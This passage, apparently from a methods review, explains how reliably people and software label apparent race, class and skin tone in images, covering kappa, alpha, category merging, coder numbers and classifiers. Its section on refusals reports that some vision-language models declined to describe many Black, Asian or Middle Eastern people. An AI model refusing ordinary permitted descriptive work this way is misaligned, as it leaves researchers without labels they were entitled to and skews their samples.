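| A's label is one step higher than B's | 0 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In the first case, the coders would rank all 100 figures in the same order from poorest to richest, but B needs less evidence of wealth to move someone up a class, so whenever they disagree, B assigns the higher class. In the second case, each coder labels 20 figures low, 60 middle and 20 high, but they don't put all the same figures in each class, and when they disagree, sometimes A assigns the higher class and sometimes B does.

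Researchers can tell these causes of disagreement apart by counting the disagreements in each direction, using only the table of both coders' labels. If most go in one direction, that suggests the coders need a clearer boundary between categories. A roughly even split suggests that they are using different cues or making mistakes. Researchers will often find a mixture of causes.

Written rules can settle some borderline cases. The MIAP coders also sorted people into young, middle and older, and their instructions told them to choose the older of two categories when unsure. That rule works because coders roughly agree on what "older" means. For class, the categories are vague. Bjornsdottir and colleagues asked observers whether a person was poor, working class, middle class, upper-middle class or upper class, without saying where one class ends and the next begins. They also asked for the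 person's annual income in steps of $10,000. Those steps have exact borders, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person earns more or less than $60,000.

It is easier to tell coders which cues to use than what to do when the cues conflict. In a pilot experiment in the supplement to *Social Judgments from Faces & Bodies*, 157 observers saw faces paired at random with other people's bodies, so a rich person's face could appear with a poor person's body. Observers called the combined image rich 52% of the time when the body was a rich person's and 41% when it was a poor person's. The rates were 48% for rich people's faces and 46% for poor people's, so on average observers gave the body far more weight. But coders who look mainly at faces would label some of these images differently from coders who look mainly at bodies, and a codebook that mentions only "appearance" allows either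 approach.

Coders may also differ in which cues they can interpret. In *Perceiving education from Facebook profile pictures* (2019), observers guessed a person's education better than chance, especially if they shared that person's educational background. Pictures of outdoor activities were a strong sign of higher education, while professional photographs could hide the signs. Two coders with similar schooling might therefore agree more than two with different schooling, partly because they recognise the same details.

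When several coders give numerical ratings, researchers can estimate the size of each problem. Hehman and colleagues divide the variation in ratings into parts. One part comes from differences between the people pictured, which is what researchers want to measure. Another comes from observers who consistently rate everyone higher or lower, which corresponds to different borders. A third comes from particular combinations of observer and face, such as when one observer finds brown eyes attractive and another prefers blue. This is close to the effect of using different cues. To separate the third part from random slips, observers have to rate at least some faces twice.

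In about 700,000 ratings of faces, Hehman and colleagues found that judgements of character, such as dominance, depended more on the observer than judgements of youth and attractiveness did. Observers also differed more when the pictures were more varied and natural. Judging class means inferring someone's circumstances, so it probably depends on the observer in much the same way as judging character. Guesses of age, by contrast, depend mostly on the face. When Bjornsdottir and colleagues attached different faces to different bodies, the face accounted for about 63% of the variation in guesses of age.

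### Income labels from 98 coders

Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, tested whether coders from different groups label income differently. They recruited 98 coders, half of them women, with 14 from each of seven ethnic groups. They used passport-style portraits of 56 people from the same seven groups, who had reported their own ethnicity, sex and income. Each coder saw 14 portraits and estimated each person's income on a sliding scale from "low" to "high". The scale showed no amounts, to avoid confusion over currencies and countries.

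Income estimates differed with the coder's ethnicity (p = 0.04) but not clearly with the coder's sex (p = 0.17). The estimates differed much more clearly with the ethnicity and sex of the person in the portrait (p < 0.001 for both). Coders from different ethnic groups did not clearly favour different ethnic groups in the portraits (p = 0.21).

This pattern fits the idea that the groups drew the lines between income levels in different places better than the idea that they relied on different cues. The scale gave no amounts, so each coder had to decide what counts as a high income. People from different countries or circumstances could reasonably decide differently and still rank the portraits in a similar order. The evidence is limited, however. Each group had only 14 coders, p = 0.04 is weak when income was one of five ratings tested, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference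 in how the groups ranked the portraits.

Agreement between coders can also be a problem. If they share a stereotype about which groups earn more, it will raise their agreement on apparent class while making the label less valid. The coders' income estimates closely followed how much status they thought the person had (a correlation of 0.78), and consistently varied with the person's ethnicity and sex. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that such labels will contain bias whoever assigns them. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in income, though, since there were only four portraits for each combination of ethnicity and sex.

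### Ten coders and no coefficient

Martens and colleagues applied class labels to pictures of older adults made with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. They used the same prompts in 2022 and 2023 and kept 153 images from the first year and 147 from the second. The ten coders met to settle their criteria, which the researchers describe as a way to ensure reliability, and then worked independently. Each coder tallied their labels in a spreadsheet, and the researchers compared the coders' average totals using analysis of variance. Middle class was by far the most common label in both years, and the distribution of labels did not change significantly.

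The article reports no agreement coefficient for class or any other label, and totals are a poor substitute because they can match even when coders disagree about many figures. If two coders each label 100 of 150 figures middle class, they may have chosen the same 100, or they may have overlapped on only 50 and disagreed about the other 100.

Similar totals are some evidence that coders drew the lines between classes in similar places, because a coder with a much lower bar for "upper class" would have counted noticeably more upper-class figures. In this study, the gap between middle class and the other labels was large compared with the differences between coders, so the finding that most figures looked middle class is probably reliable. It may be partly an effect of the scale, though, since "middle" is a natural choice for an unsure coder who doesn't want to write "unknown".

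The finding that upper-class figures outnumbered lower-class ones in 2023 is less secure, because it depends on relatively few figures and on where each coder drew the two class boundaries. To check it, the researchers would need a spreadsheet with one row per image and one column per coder. They could then calculate kappa for class and see which figures the coders disagreed on and whether the disagreements were mostly in one direction.

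## Do skin-tone scales, fewer categories or more coders help?

When coders disagree about race or class, researchers usually try to improve agreement before dropping the variable. They may switch from race to skin tone, merge categories, add coders or train the ones they have. All of these can raise the agreement coefficient, but they don't always improve the labels.

### Skin tone in place of race

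Skin tone seems easier to label than race because a codebook can show coders the colours to choose from. Most image studies use one of two skin-tone scales.

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed the six-level Fitzpatrick scale in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Doctors assign the levels by asking patients how easily they burn and tan, which coders can't do with people in photographs. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* that the original scale had no colours. Researchers have since added them.

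The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the ten-shade Monk scale with Google, which released it in 2022 to represent a wider range of skin tones. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, note that no public document explains the choice or spacing of the shades. They compared the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures the colour of skin it touches. The Monk levels followed the measured colour somewhat better, but people at different levels of either scale often had similar measured skin colour.

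Labeling skin tone instead of race or ethnicity doesn't guarantee better agreement. In the PHASE photographs, coders agreed less on six levels of skin tone (kappa 0.24) than on eight ethnic categories (0.41). Cu and colleagues had three coders use the Monk scale and an older scale to label the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients, cropped from photographs. The Monk scale was no more reliable than the older one, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for each.

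These coders disagreed mainly about where one category ends and the next begins. Each was consistent when labelling the same images again, and all three ranked the patients in nearly the same order (Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90 for Fitzpatrick and 0.85 for Monk). But they gave the same skin different scores. According to *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys* (Gordon, Branigan and colleagues, 2024), researchers need coders to give identical scores when comparing average skin tone between groups, but the same ranking may be enough to test whether darker skin is associated with another variable.

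### What a visible face adds

Cropping the patients' faces into patches may have made the task harder. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with 165 participants in the United States, most of them crowd workers. Each labelled six images under one of eight conditions, which combined the two scales, two scale directions (light to dark or dark to light) and two kinds of image (portraits, or medical pictures of skin without a whole face). Participants marked the lightest and darkest tones they thought plausible on a continuous bar, which let the researchers measure both how much people disagreed with one another and how unsure each person was.

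Participants agreed more when they could see a face. Neither the scale nor its direction had a clear effect on agreement. People generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light (p = 0.029), so they were more confident, though not necessarily more accurate.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that seeing a face may help coders agree on skin tone because it shows the person's likely race, which would be a problem for a label meant to replace race. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports this suggestion. The researchers photographed four Black and four White people with three cameras and measured their skin with a colorimeter. Then 1,523 volunteers each labelled one photograph of every person, using either the Monk scale or a new ten-level scale.

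The volunteers rated consistently, with intraclass correlations of 0.81 to 0.92. But Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers all rated Black people about two levels darker than White people with the same measured lightness. The lightness of the photographs couldn't explain the gap. Only two Black–White pairs had closely matched skin, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss because it was consistent across cameras and volunteers.

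Skin-tone labels may still suit a study of how dark people look to viewers, but they are a poor substitute for measured skin colour, and race can still influence the coder's judgement. Ratings also depend on how the scale is displayed. When Cook and colleagues asked volunteers to rate their own skin, those who saw the Monk scale on a white background rated themselves 0.7 levels lighter, on average, than those who saw it on grey.

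### Photographers, crowd workers and instruments

Expert coders may not be worth the cost. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) recruited five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. The photographers used the Monk scale to label people in good lighting and, a week later, the same people in more difficult lighting. The median label from the photographers in India was within one level of Monk's own label for 88.9% of images, compared with 83.4% for those in the United States.

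The researchers then trained crowd coders in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. With five coders per region, the median of all 25 labels was within one level of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The average distance was 0.78 levels, about the same as for the photographers. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because its median came from 25 people and each photographers' median came from five. "Within one level" is also a lenient test, since it usually accepts three of the ten shades.

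Coders' location still affected their labels. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose levels 3 to 5 and those in the United States levels 5 to 7. The crowd labels also differed by region, even though coders within each region agreed closely.

Instruments can also disagree about skin tone. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same reading when the measurement was repeated, but one consistently gave much darker readings than the other. The device with the darker readings put one participant who reported very light skin in the darkest category. Such devices also require the person to be present. When Weir and colleagues instead calculated skin colour from close-up photographs, the results barely agreed with the colorimeter readings (intraclass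 correlations of 0.00 to 0.19).

Papers often report too little for readers to judge any of this. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that used skin-tone labels. Only nine described the labelling procedure in detail, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone. Four used racial terms such as "Asian-skin" as skin-tone categories, which brings back the racial labelling that skin tone was meant to avoid.

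### Why 39% exact agreement can score higher than 60%

Coders using a long scale often differ by only one level, so exact agreement can look poor. Dinour and Shefchik (2024), in *Representation Matters*, studied 2,231 stock photographs of breastfeeding. Pairs of trained students matched skin to an 11-tone palette and chose the same tone for about 60% of parents and children. In 87% of the disagreements, their labels were one tone apart.

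In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three coders use the Monk scale to label face photographs of 1,000 people, chosen to include 100 at each level. Exact agreement was only 38.8%, but 88% of labels were within one level. Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.935, far above the usual thresholds.

Dinour and Shefchik don't report alpha, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the tones are treated as evenly spaced numbers, the observed disagreement is the average squared gap between two coders' labels, and the expected disagreement is twice the variance of all the labels. For the parents, these are about 0.6 and 1.7, so alpha is about 0.64. The students matched each other more often than the coders in the face study did, but the students' alpha was much lower.

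The difference comes from the range of people pictured. Matias and colleagues had equal numbers at each of ten levels, so random pairs of labels would differ greatly and a one-level error is small by comparison. In the breastfeeding photographs, 96% of the parents had light skin, so a one-tone error is large relative to the variation. An alpha of 0.935 is good evidence that coders can tell very light from very dark skin, but not that they can reliably tell level 4 from level 5. Treating the ten levels as unordered categories gives a kappa of only about 0.32 for the same labels.

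### What merging categories gains and loses

Merging neighbouring categories removes disagreements between them. For apparent class, suppose two coders label 100 people as follows.

| | B: low | B: middle | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A: middle | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| A: high | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The coders agree on 60 of the 100 people. Each coder labels 20 people "low", 60 "middle" and 20 "high", so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 0.29.

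If the researchers merge "middle" and "high" into "not low", the coders agree that 10 figures are low and 70 are not, so agreement rises to 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. The table compares this with other ways of treating the same 100 pairs of labels.

| Treatment | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate levels | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
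| Low against not low | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Middle against low or high | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Three levels, linear weights | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Three levels, quadratic weights | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Linear weighting gives the same kappa as the merger here. The scale has two borders, one between low and middle and one between middle and high. With linear weights, the credit for a pair of labels equals the share of borders that have both labels on the same side. Weighted agreement is therefore the average of agreement on "low or not" and agreement on "high or not". These two splits have the same kappa in this symmetrical table, but in a real table their kappas usually differ, and weighted kappa falls between them.

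Weighting gives the same improvement without discarding any information. After the merger, the study can no longer report how many figures look affluent, or whether rich and middle-class people appear in different settings. The coders are also no better at recognising poverty, since each labels 20 people low and they agree on only 10.

Merging categories makes sense when the study is about the broader category. If a study asks how often people with depression look poor, "low" against "not low" measures that directly, and disagreements about who looks rich don't matter. But there are three ways to merge three levels into two, and kappa in the example ranges from 0.17 to 0.375 depending on which is used. Researchers who try all three and keep the one with the highest kappa are partly selecting for luck, so the codebook should specify the merger before coding begins.

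Small groups can also force researchers to merge categories. Dinour and Shefchik planned to compare parents with light, medium and dark skin, but only 64 parents fell into the medium group and 31 into the dark group, so they combined the two as "non-light". Because 93% of the coders' disagreements had been among the three lightest tones, the merger also removed most of the disagreements. Based on the published figures, at least 97% of the original label pairs would then match, with a kappa of roughly 0.67 or higher. The study can now compare light and non-light parents, but two thirds of the non-light group have medium skin, so its findings may not hold for parents with dark skin.

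Merging skin tones into "lighter" and "darker" is common, and it raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.59 in PHASE. But the merged label can end up recording race instead of skin tone. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the average Monk label was below about 5 for every photograph of a White person and above it for every photograph of a Black person. Splitting the averages at that point would have put every White person in the lighter group and every Black person in the darker group, including Black and White people whose measured skin was equally light.

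### How many coders are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of several coders' averaged labels. It has the same form as Cronbach's alpha, with r as the reliability of a single coder and k as the number of coders:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solved for k, this gives the number of coders needed to reach a target R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.80, a study needs 4(1 − r)/r coders, where r is the reliability of one coder. That is 4 coders if r is 0.5, and 16 if r is 0.2.

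| Reliability of one coder | Coders needed for 0.80 | Coders needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

The Sora 2 depression study had a kappa of 0.20 for apparent class. If that is a rough measure of one coder's reliability, a similar study would need about 16 coders for a dependable average. The formula applies to numerical ratings, so the researchers would have to score low, middle and high as numbers and decide how to handle "unclear".

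Cu and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.66 for the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.64 for the Monk scale, but these are for the average of their three coders' ratings. Those figures imply that a single coder's reliability was only 0.39 and 0.37, respectively, close to the alpha of 0.41. Researchers using one coder per image should expect the lower figures.

Schumann and colleagues used the formula to plan future skin-tone studies. They recommend five coders for well-lit photographs, one in each of five regions, and ten for difficult photographs, two in each region. Most projects use three coders. Collecting the extra labels only for difficult images is a sensible way to limit the cost.

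The formula works only if coders' errors are independent. Suppose the labels vary for three reasons: real differences between the people pictured (variance 1), a stereotype that all coders share (variance 1) and each coder's own errors (variance 2). Two coders' labels then have a correlation of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for four coders. But averaging four coders' labels reduces only the variance from individual errors, from 2 to 0.5, and leaves the shared stereotype unchanged. The total variance is then 2.5, of which real differences account for 1/2.5, or 40%. With a thousand coders they would account for just under 50%.

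The volunteers who saw Black people as darker than equally light-skinned White people shared a bias. Recruiting coders from several regions or backgrounds can help if their biases differ, but not if they all have the same one.

### Training, discussion and majority votes

Training can improve validity if it teaches coders a standard from outside the team. Schumann and colleagues published 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people in varied poses and lighting, with labels that Monk approved. Coders can use them to learn what a given skin-tone level looks like in a dark room or bright sunlight. Matias and colleagues gave their coders reference images and a ten-page protocol with instructions not to infer skin tone from race or lighting. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so we don't know how much the training helped.

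Discussion within a team mainly gives coders a shared convention, as it did for the ten coders who labelled pictures of older adults. Suppose two coders keep disagreeing about whether people in plain, clean clothes are "low" or "middle" class. They would raise kappa equally by settling on either label, but they would record far more poverty if they chose "low", and they still wouldn't know how viewers would see these people.

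Researchers can test whether a convention reflects more than one team's habits by giving the written codebook to new coders who weren't at the meeting, or by asking a sample of the intended viewers to label some of the disputed images. If the new coders disagree with the team, the codebook is missing a rule. If untrained viewers disagree with the team's labels, the convention may be wrong for a study of how audiences perceive people.

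Majority votes also make labels look more settled than they are. With three coders and two categories, at least two coders always agree, even if they all label at random. Dinour and Shefchik sent disagreements to a third student, after which at least two of the three agreed at least 98% of the time on every variable, including skin tone. This is weak evidence that the skin-tone labels are reliable, since most disagreements were between neighbouring tones and the third student often only had to pick one of the two. The 60% from the first round, which they also report, is more informative.

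Sending only disagreements to a third coder also means that nobody reviews the cases where the first two made the same mistake.

A majority vote among independent coders improves accuracy on images that most coders would label correctly, but reduces it on images that most would get wrong. For example, if a misleading cue gives each of three coders a 40% chance of choosing the right one of two labels, the majority will be right only 35% of the time.

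### Estimating each coder's error rates

A majority vote gives every coder equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how often each coder makes each kind of error and weights their labels accordingly. It assumes that every image has one true category and that, among images in the same true category, coders make errors independently of one another.

The calculation usually starts by treating the majority labels as correct. It estimates how common each category is and how often each coder assigns each label to images in each category. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each image belongs to each category. These probabilities replace the majority labels, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

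For example, suppose the model estimates that 20% of figures look poor. Coder A writes "low" for 90% of the poor figures and 5% of the others. Coders B and C are less accurate, and each writes "low" for 60% of the poor figures and 30% of the others. For one figure, A writes "low" but B and C write "not low". The probabilities of those labels are:

- if the figure is poor: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
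- if it is not: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the figure is poor is 0.0288/(0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%. The majority vote would have been "not low".

The model is useful when coders differ in skill or draw the boundaries between categories in different places, as the three coders of hospital patients seem to have done. But it needs at least three coders to estimate their error rates without further assumptions, and most of the image audits used two. With two coders and two categories, the agreement table has only three independent numbers, too few to estimate the model's five unknowns.

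Its assumptions are also doubtful for apparent race and class. If most coders share a stereotype, their errors aren't independent, and the model will treat the stereotyped labels as correct and give a high error rate to a coder who doesn't share the stereotype. In a team of four American coders and one Ghanaian, the model might rate the Ghanaian as careless for seeing the faces as other Ghanaians would. A study of "perceived race" may have no single true category for the model to recover.

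### Keeping every label

Researchers can also publish all the labels instead of reducing them to one. For *FACET*, a collection of 32,000 images for testing computer-vision systems, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues asked three coders to choose at least two neighbouring Monk levels for each person. The dataset records how often each level was chosen. One guitarist has one vote for level 3, two for level 4, three for level 5 and one for level 6. A single label of 5 would have hidden the four votes for other levels. Some of this spread comes from the instructions, though, because even a coder who was certain of one level had to choose a second.

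Researchers can use these votes directly. If three of five coders see a figure as poor and two as middle class, the figure counts as 0.6 poor and 0.4 middle class. In a study of audiences, the split is also a result, because it estimates how differently viewers see the same picture.

A few coders give only a crude estimate of how viewers would split. If 60% of viewers would call a person poor and 40% middle class, three randomly chosen coders will all agree 28% of the time, and the person's class will look clear-cut. Ten coders will all agree less than 1% of the time.

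The votes also can't show whether individual coders were unsure. A three-to-two split between "low" and "middle" could come from five hesitant coders, or from three who were certain of "low" and two who were certain of "middle". Asking each coder for a range, as Barrett and colleagues did, distinguishes these cases. Wide, overlapping ranges suggest that the picture gives too little information, while narrow ranges far apart suggest that coders see the person differently or place the category boundaries differently.

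## Do automated classifiers label more reliably than people?

Paying five or ten people to label every image is expensive, so researchers who audit image generators or large photograph collections often use software instead. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used the open-source program DeepFace to label the gender of 8,100 AI-generated people. Software repeats its own labels much more consistently than people do, and it usually matches people's labels of gender in clear portraits. On race, it has matched human coders about as well as they match each other, but different programs can label the same faces differently.

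### How software replaces the coder

Most audits start with a detector that finds each face or person and crops the image around it. One of three kinds of software then assigns the label.

- A face classifier is a neural network that researchers have trained on labelled photographs. It gives each new face one of the same labels. FairFace, one of the most widely used, is both a photograph collection and a classifier trained on it.
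- CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, scores how well a picture fits a phrase. Researchers compare the scores for "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and take the higher one.
- A vision-language model, such as recent versions of GPT and Gemini, answers written questions about a picture, so researchers can give it much the same codebook as a human coder.

The standard FairFace classifier sorts faces into seven races and two genders. Boston University's *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* gives human coders ten racial categories, including "two or more races", and lets them answer that they can't distinguish a person's gender. A team that uses FairFace adopts its categories, whether or not they suit the team's question.

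The detector also affects the results, because a person it misses never gets a label. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports replacing two face detectors that had missed many faces in generated portraits.

### Why running it twice is not a second opinion

Running a model twice on the same images and comparing the labels tests repeatability, as does asking one coder to label the images again. It doesn't test whether another judge would agree. For example, a program that labelled everyone "middle class" would give the same labels every time, even if other judges disagreed with them.

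*What Does the Model See?* (2026) tested six fairly small vision-language models, which coded news videos on nine variables, such as whether a story involved conflict. When the researchers reran 50 videos with identical settings, each model gave the same code 97.3–99.8% of the time. But on the seven variables with a published human test, the six models' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.27–0.70, compared with 0.82–1.00 for two trained people. A model's consistency across runs was therefore a poor guide to its agreement with other models. These variables were not demographic, and larger models might agree more often.

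Averaging many runs of one model doesn't help much either, because every run shares the model's consistent errors.

Comparing different models is a better test, though the models may have learned from many of the same web images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* therefore used three models with different language components and training data. The models' agreement on gender across 3 million cropped images of people had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.735. Much of the disagreement was about when to answer "unclear".

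Researchers can also lose the ability to repeat a model's labels. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, defines a model coder as a specific combination of model version, prompt and settings, and notes that companies routinely update or withdraw versions. Researchers can save a copy of an open model, but they may be unable to rerun a commercial one a year later.

### Four face collections, four versions of race

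*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) provides early evidence that classifiers learn different rules for labeling race from different training data. Khan and Fu used four photograph collections that researchers rely on to test software for racial bias, all of which sort faces into Black, White, Asian and South Asian (or Indian). They trained one classifier on each collection, reasoning that it would learn the rules behind that collection's labels, and then tested it on the other three.

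| Classifier's training collection | Accuracy on the same collection | Average accuracy on the other three | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% | 13.1% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% | 5.4% |

The drop could simply reflect kinds of faces that were missing from the classifiers' training data. BFW, for instance, contains only 800 people. To test this, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. These classifiers had a third as many faces to learn from, but three trained on the same collection usually agreed with one another more than the four trained on different collections did. On FairFace's photographs, for example, the average kappa was 0.596 for the groups of three and 0.549 for the group of four. LAOFIW was the exception. The gap is modest and may arise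 partly because photographs within a collection resemble one another.

A second test used several photographs of each person. The classifiers almost always agreed about some people and repeatedly disagreed about others, whereas random errors would have spread the disagreements thinly over many people. This suggests that the boundaries between races differ from one collection to another, so people near a boundary get conflicting labels across their photographs.

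Across the four collections, kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Khan and Fu then gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, with 27 to 49 faces per group.

| Region | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
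| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

These kappas probably don't use the standard Fleiss formula, which would give a value near zero if nearly every Korean face got the label "Asian". Khan and Fu may have used a fixed chance rate instead. If that rate was one in four, for four categories, any two classifiers agreed on about 97% of the Korean faces and 51% of the Balochi faces.

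Random error would not fall mostly on the same ethnic groups. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections partly encode stereotypes. On this view, the collections contain a narrow range of Black faces, so classifiers agree about who is Black but agree less about Ethiopians. The samples are small, but the pattern appears in all four regions. Human observers also disagree most about people who could fit several categories, so the classifiers may have copied an existing problem.

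### Vision-language models and human coders on the same images

When at least two people label the same images as a classifier, their agreement with each other shows how well the classifier could reasonably be expected to do. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, two people and a classifier labelled the apparent race of people in 648 images. The two people had a kappa of 0.654 with each other, and the classifier's average kappa with them was nearly as high, at 0.638. The classifier and the people also tended to confuse the same groups, such as White, Latino and Middle Eastern.

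That result is encouraging, but the researchers used the classifier's own labels to select equal numbers of images, which probably raised all the kappas. The classifier's training data is also a concern. For each race, they collected a million crops from images whose captions contained a related word, such as a country's name. They kept a crop only if three vision-language models all assigned the race the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the crops for Black people and 2.7% for Latinos.

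Some of that gap comes from the captions, since a caption that mentions Mexico may describe a photograph of a tourist. Still, the only Latino faces the classifier was trained on were those on which three models and a caption agreed. It reached 92% precision and 91% recall for Latinos on test images chosen the same way, but those figures are weak evidence of its accuracy on the faces that the selection removed.

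*FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA-4 on 469 generated images with varied settings and cultures. The models' labels matched the gender requested in the prompt for 98–99% of images and the age for 81–93%, but the race for only 40–48%. On FairFace's photographs, their labels matched the dataset's race labels 71–88% of the time.

The low scores for race may be partly due to the test's design. The pictures include Middle Eastern people, but the shortened instructions printed in the paper have no such category. No human coders labelled the pictures, so we can't tell whether people would have matched the prompts more often. Current models are much more capable than the three tested, but a better model still can't settle which label an ambiguous figure should get.

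Two models can also agree with each other and differ from people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) had people and two vision-language models rate how stereotypical generated images were. The models' ratings correlated well with people's on race, gender, profession and age (0.84), and less well on other subjects (0.51 and 0.60). But for a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, people gave an average rating of 0.42 and both models gave 4.00.

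| Study | What was labelled | People with each other | Software with people | Programs with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does the Model See?* | Seven variables in news videos | Alpha 0.82–1.00 | Alpha 0.52–0.87 (best method) | Alpha 0.27–0.70 |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | Race, 648 images | Kappa 0.654 | Kappa 0.638 | – |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | Gender, 3 million crops | – | – | Kappa 0.735 |
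| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* | Race and gender, 1,832 generated faces | – | – | Alpha 0.94 for each |

The 0.94 comes from faces whose prompts named a race and gender, which probably raised it, as in SynPain.

None of these studies had models sort people into low, middle and high class. Poor agreement between people would limit what we could learn from such a test. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, the two coders agreed on apparent class for 56% of figures. A model could match both coders on those figures but at most one of them on the rest, so its average agreement with the two could not exceed 78%.

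### Refusals and unclear people

Vision-language models sometimes decline to describe a person. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on pictures of people from five racial groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused to describe 35% of Black people and 51% of Asian people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused to describe 49% of Middle Eastern people and 65% of Asian people. If researchers started with equal numbers from each group and discarded Qwen2-VL's refusals, Asian people would make up about 16.5% of the remaining sample instead of 20%.

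Rewriting the prompt to prevent refusals may produce worse labels. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), models inferred gender or race from names, not pictures, and every prompt that lowered the refusal rate also lowered accuracy on the names that received a label. A model that has to answer may guess, as a human coder might when there is no "unclear" option.

The opposite problem, assigning a label when none can be determined, is probably more common. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automated detectors with two people's gender labels for 6,000 generated images. The human labellers could not determine a gender in 12.48% of the images, because these showed no person, several people or someone's back. Detectors based on CLIP alone often labelled such images anyway. Earlier studies had reported that CLIP-based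 detectors matched people's labels 98–99% of the time.

Discarding low-confidence labels can make bias estimates worse. One detector that dropped every image for which CLIP's confidence was below 90% lost 80.9% of the clear images and overstated one generator's gender bias by 26.95%. One likely reason is that its bias score tends to rise by chance when fewer images remain. The score is the gap between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divided by their total and averaged across prompts. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.18 by chance with 20 images per prompt, and 0.375 with only four.

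Lyu and colleagues got much closer to the human result, within 0.47–1.23%, by using separate programs to remove images without exactly one clear face and then labelling gender with CLIP.

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, found that models can agree on a wrong answer. They asked three vision-language models whether a person's gender was visible in each of 8,000 photographs, and the models agreed well (Fleiss's kappa 0.68). In 382 photographs, all three answered yes although the original human coder had said no. The researchers checked 50 of these and found the models right in only 18%. In the rest, the models had mostly assigned a gender to statues, drawings and dolls, and sometimes to people whose gender was indistinguishable.

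For age, the models were right in 64% of the checked cases, and the human coder had missed something. The software is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with human labels, and researchers have to look at the images to find out.

Many tests exclude ambiguous cases. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced users whose age, gender or race was ambiguous before testing GPT-5 on 263 social media profiles.

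### The choice of program can change the answer

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* tested CLIP on FairFace's photographs and found that it labelled 212 of 500 White people Latino. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also found CLIP weak on race, though perfect on gender, while the FairFace classifier did well on both. Yet in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, CLIP's labels matched the requested race about 95% of the time. Differences in the images and categories probably explain much of the gap. For example, CLIP can't label White people Latino if the list has no Latino category.

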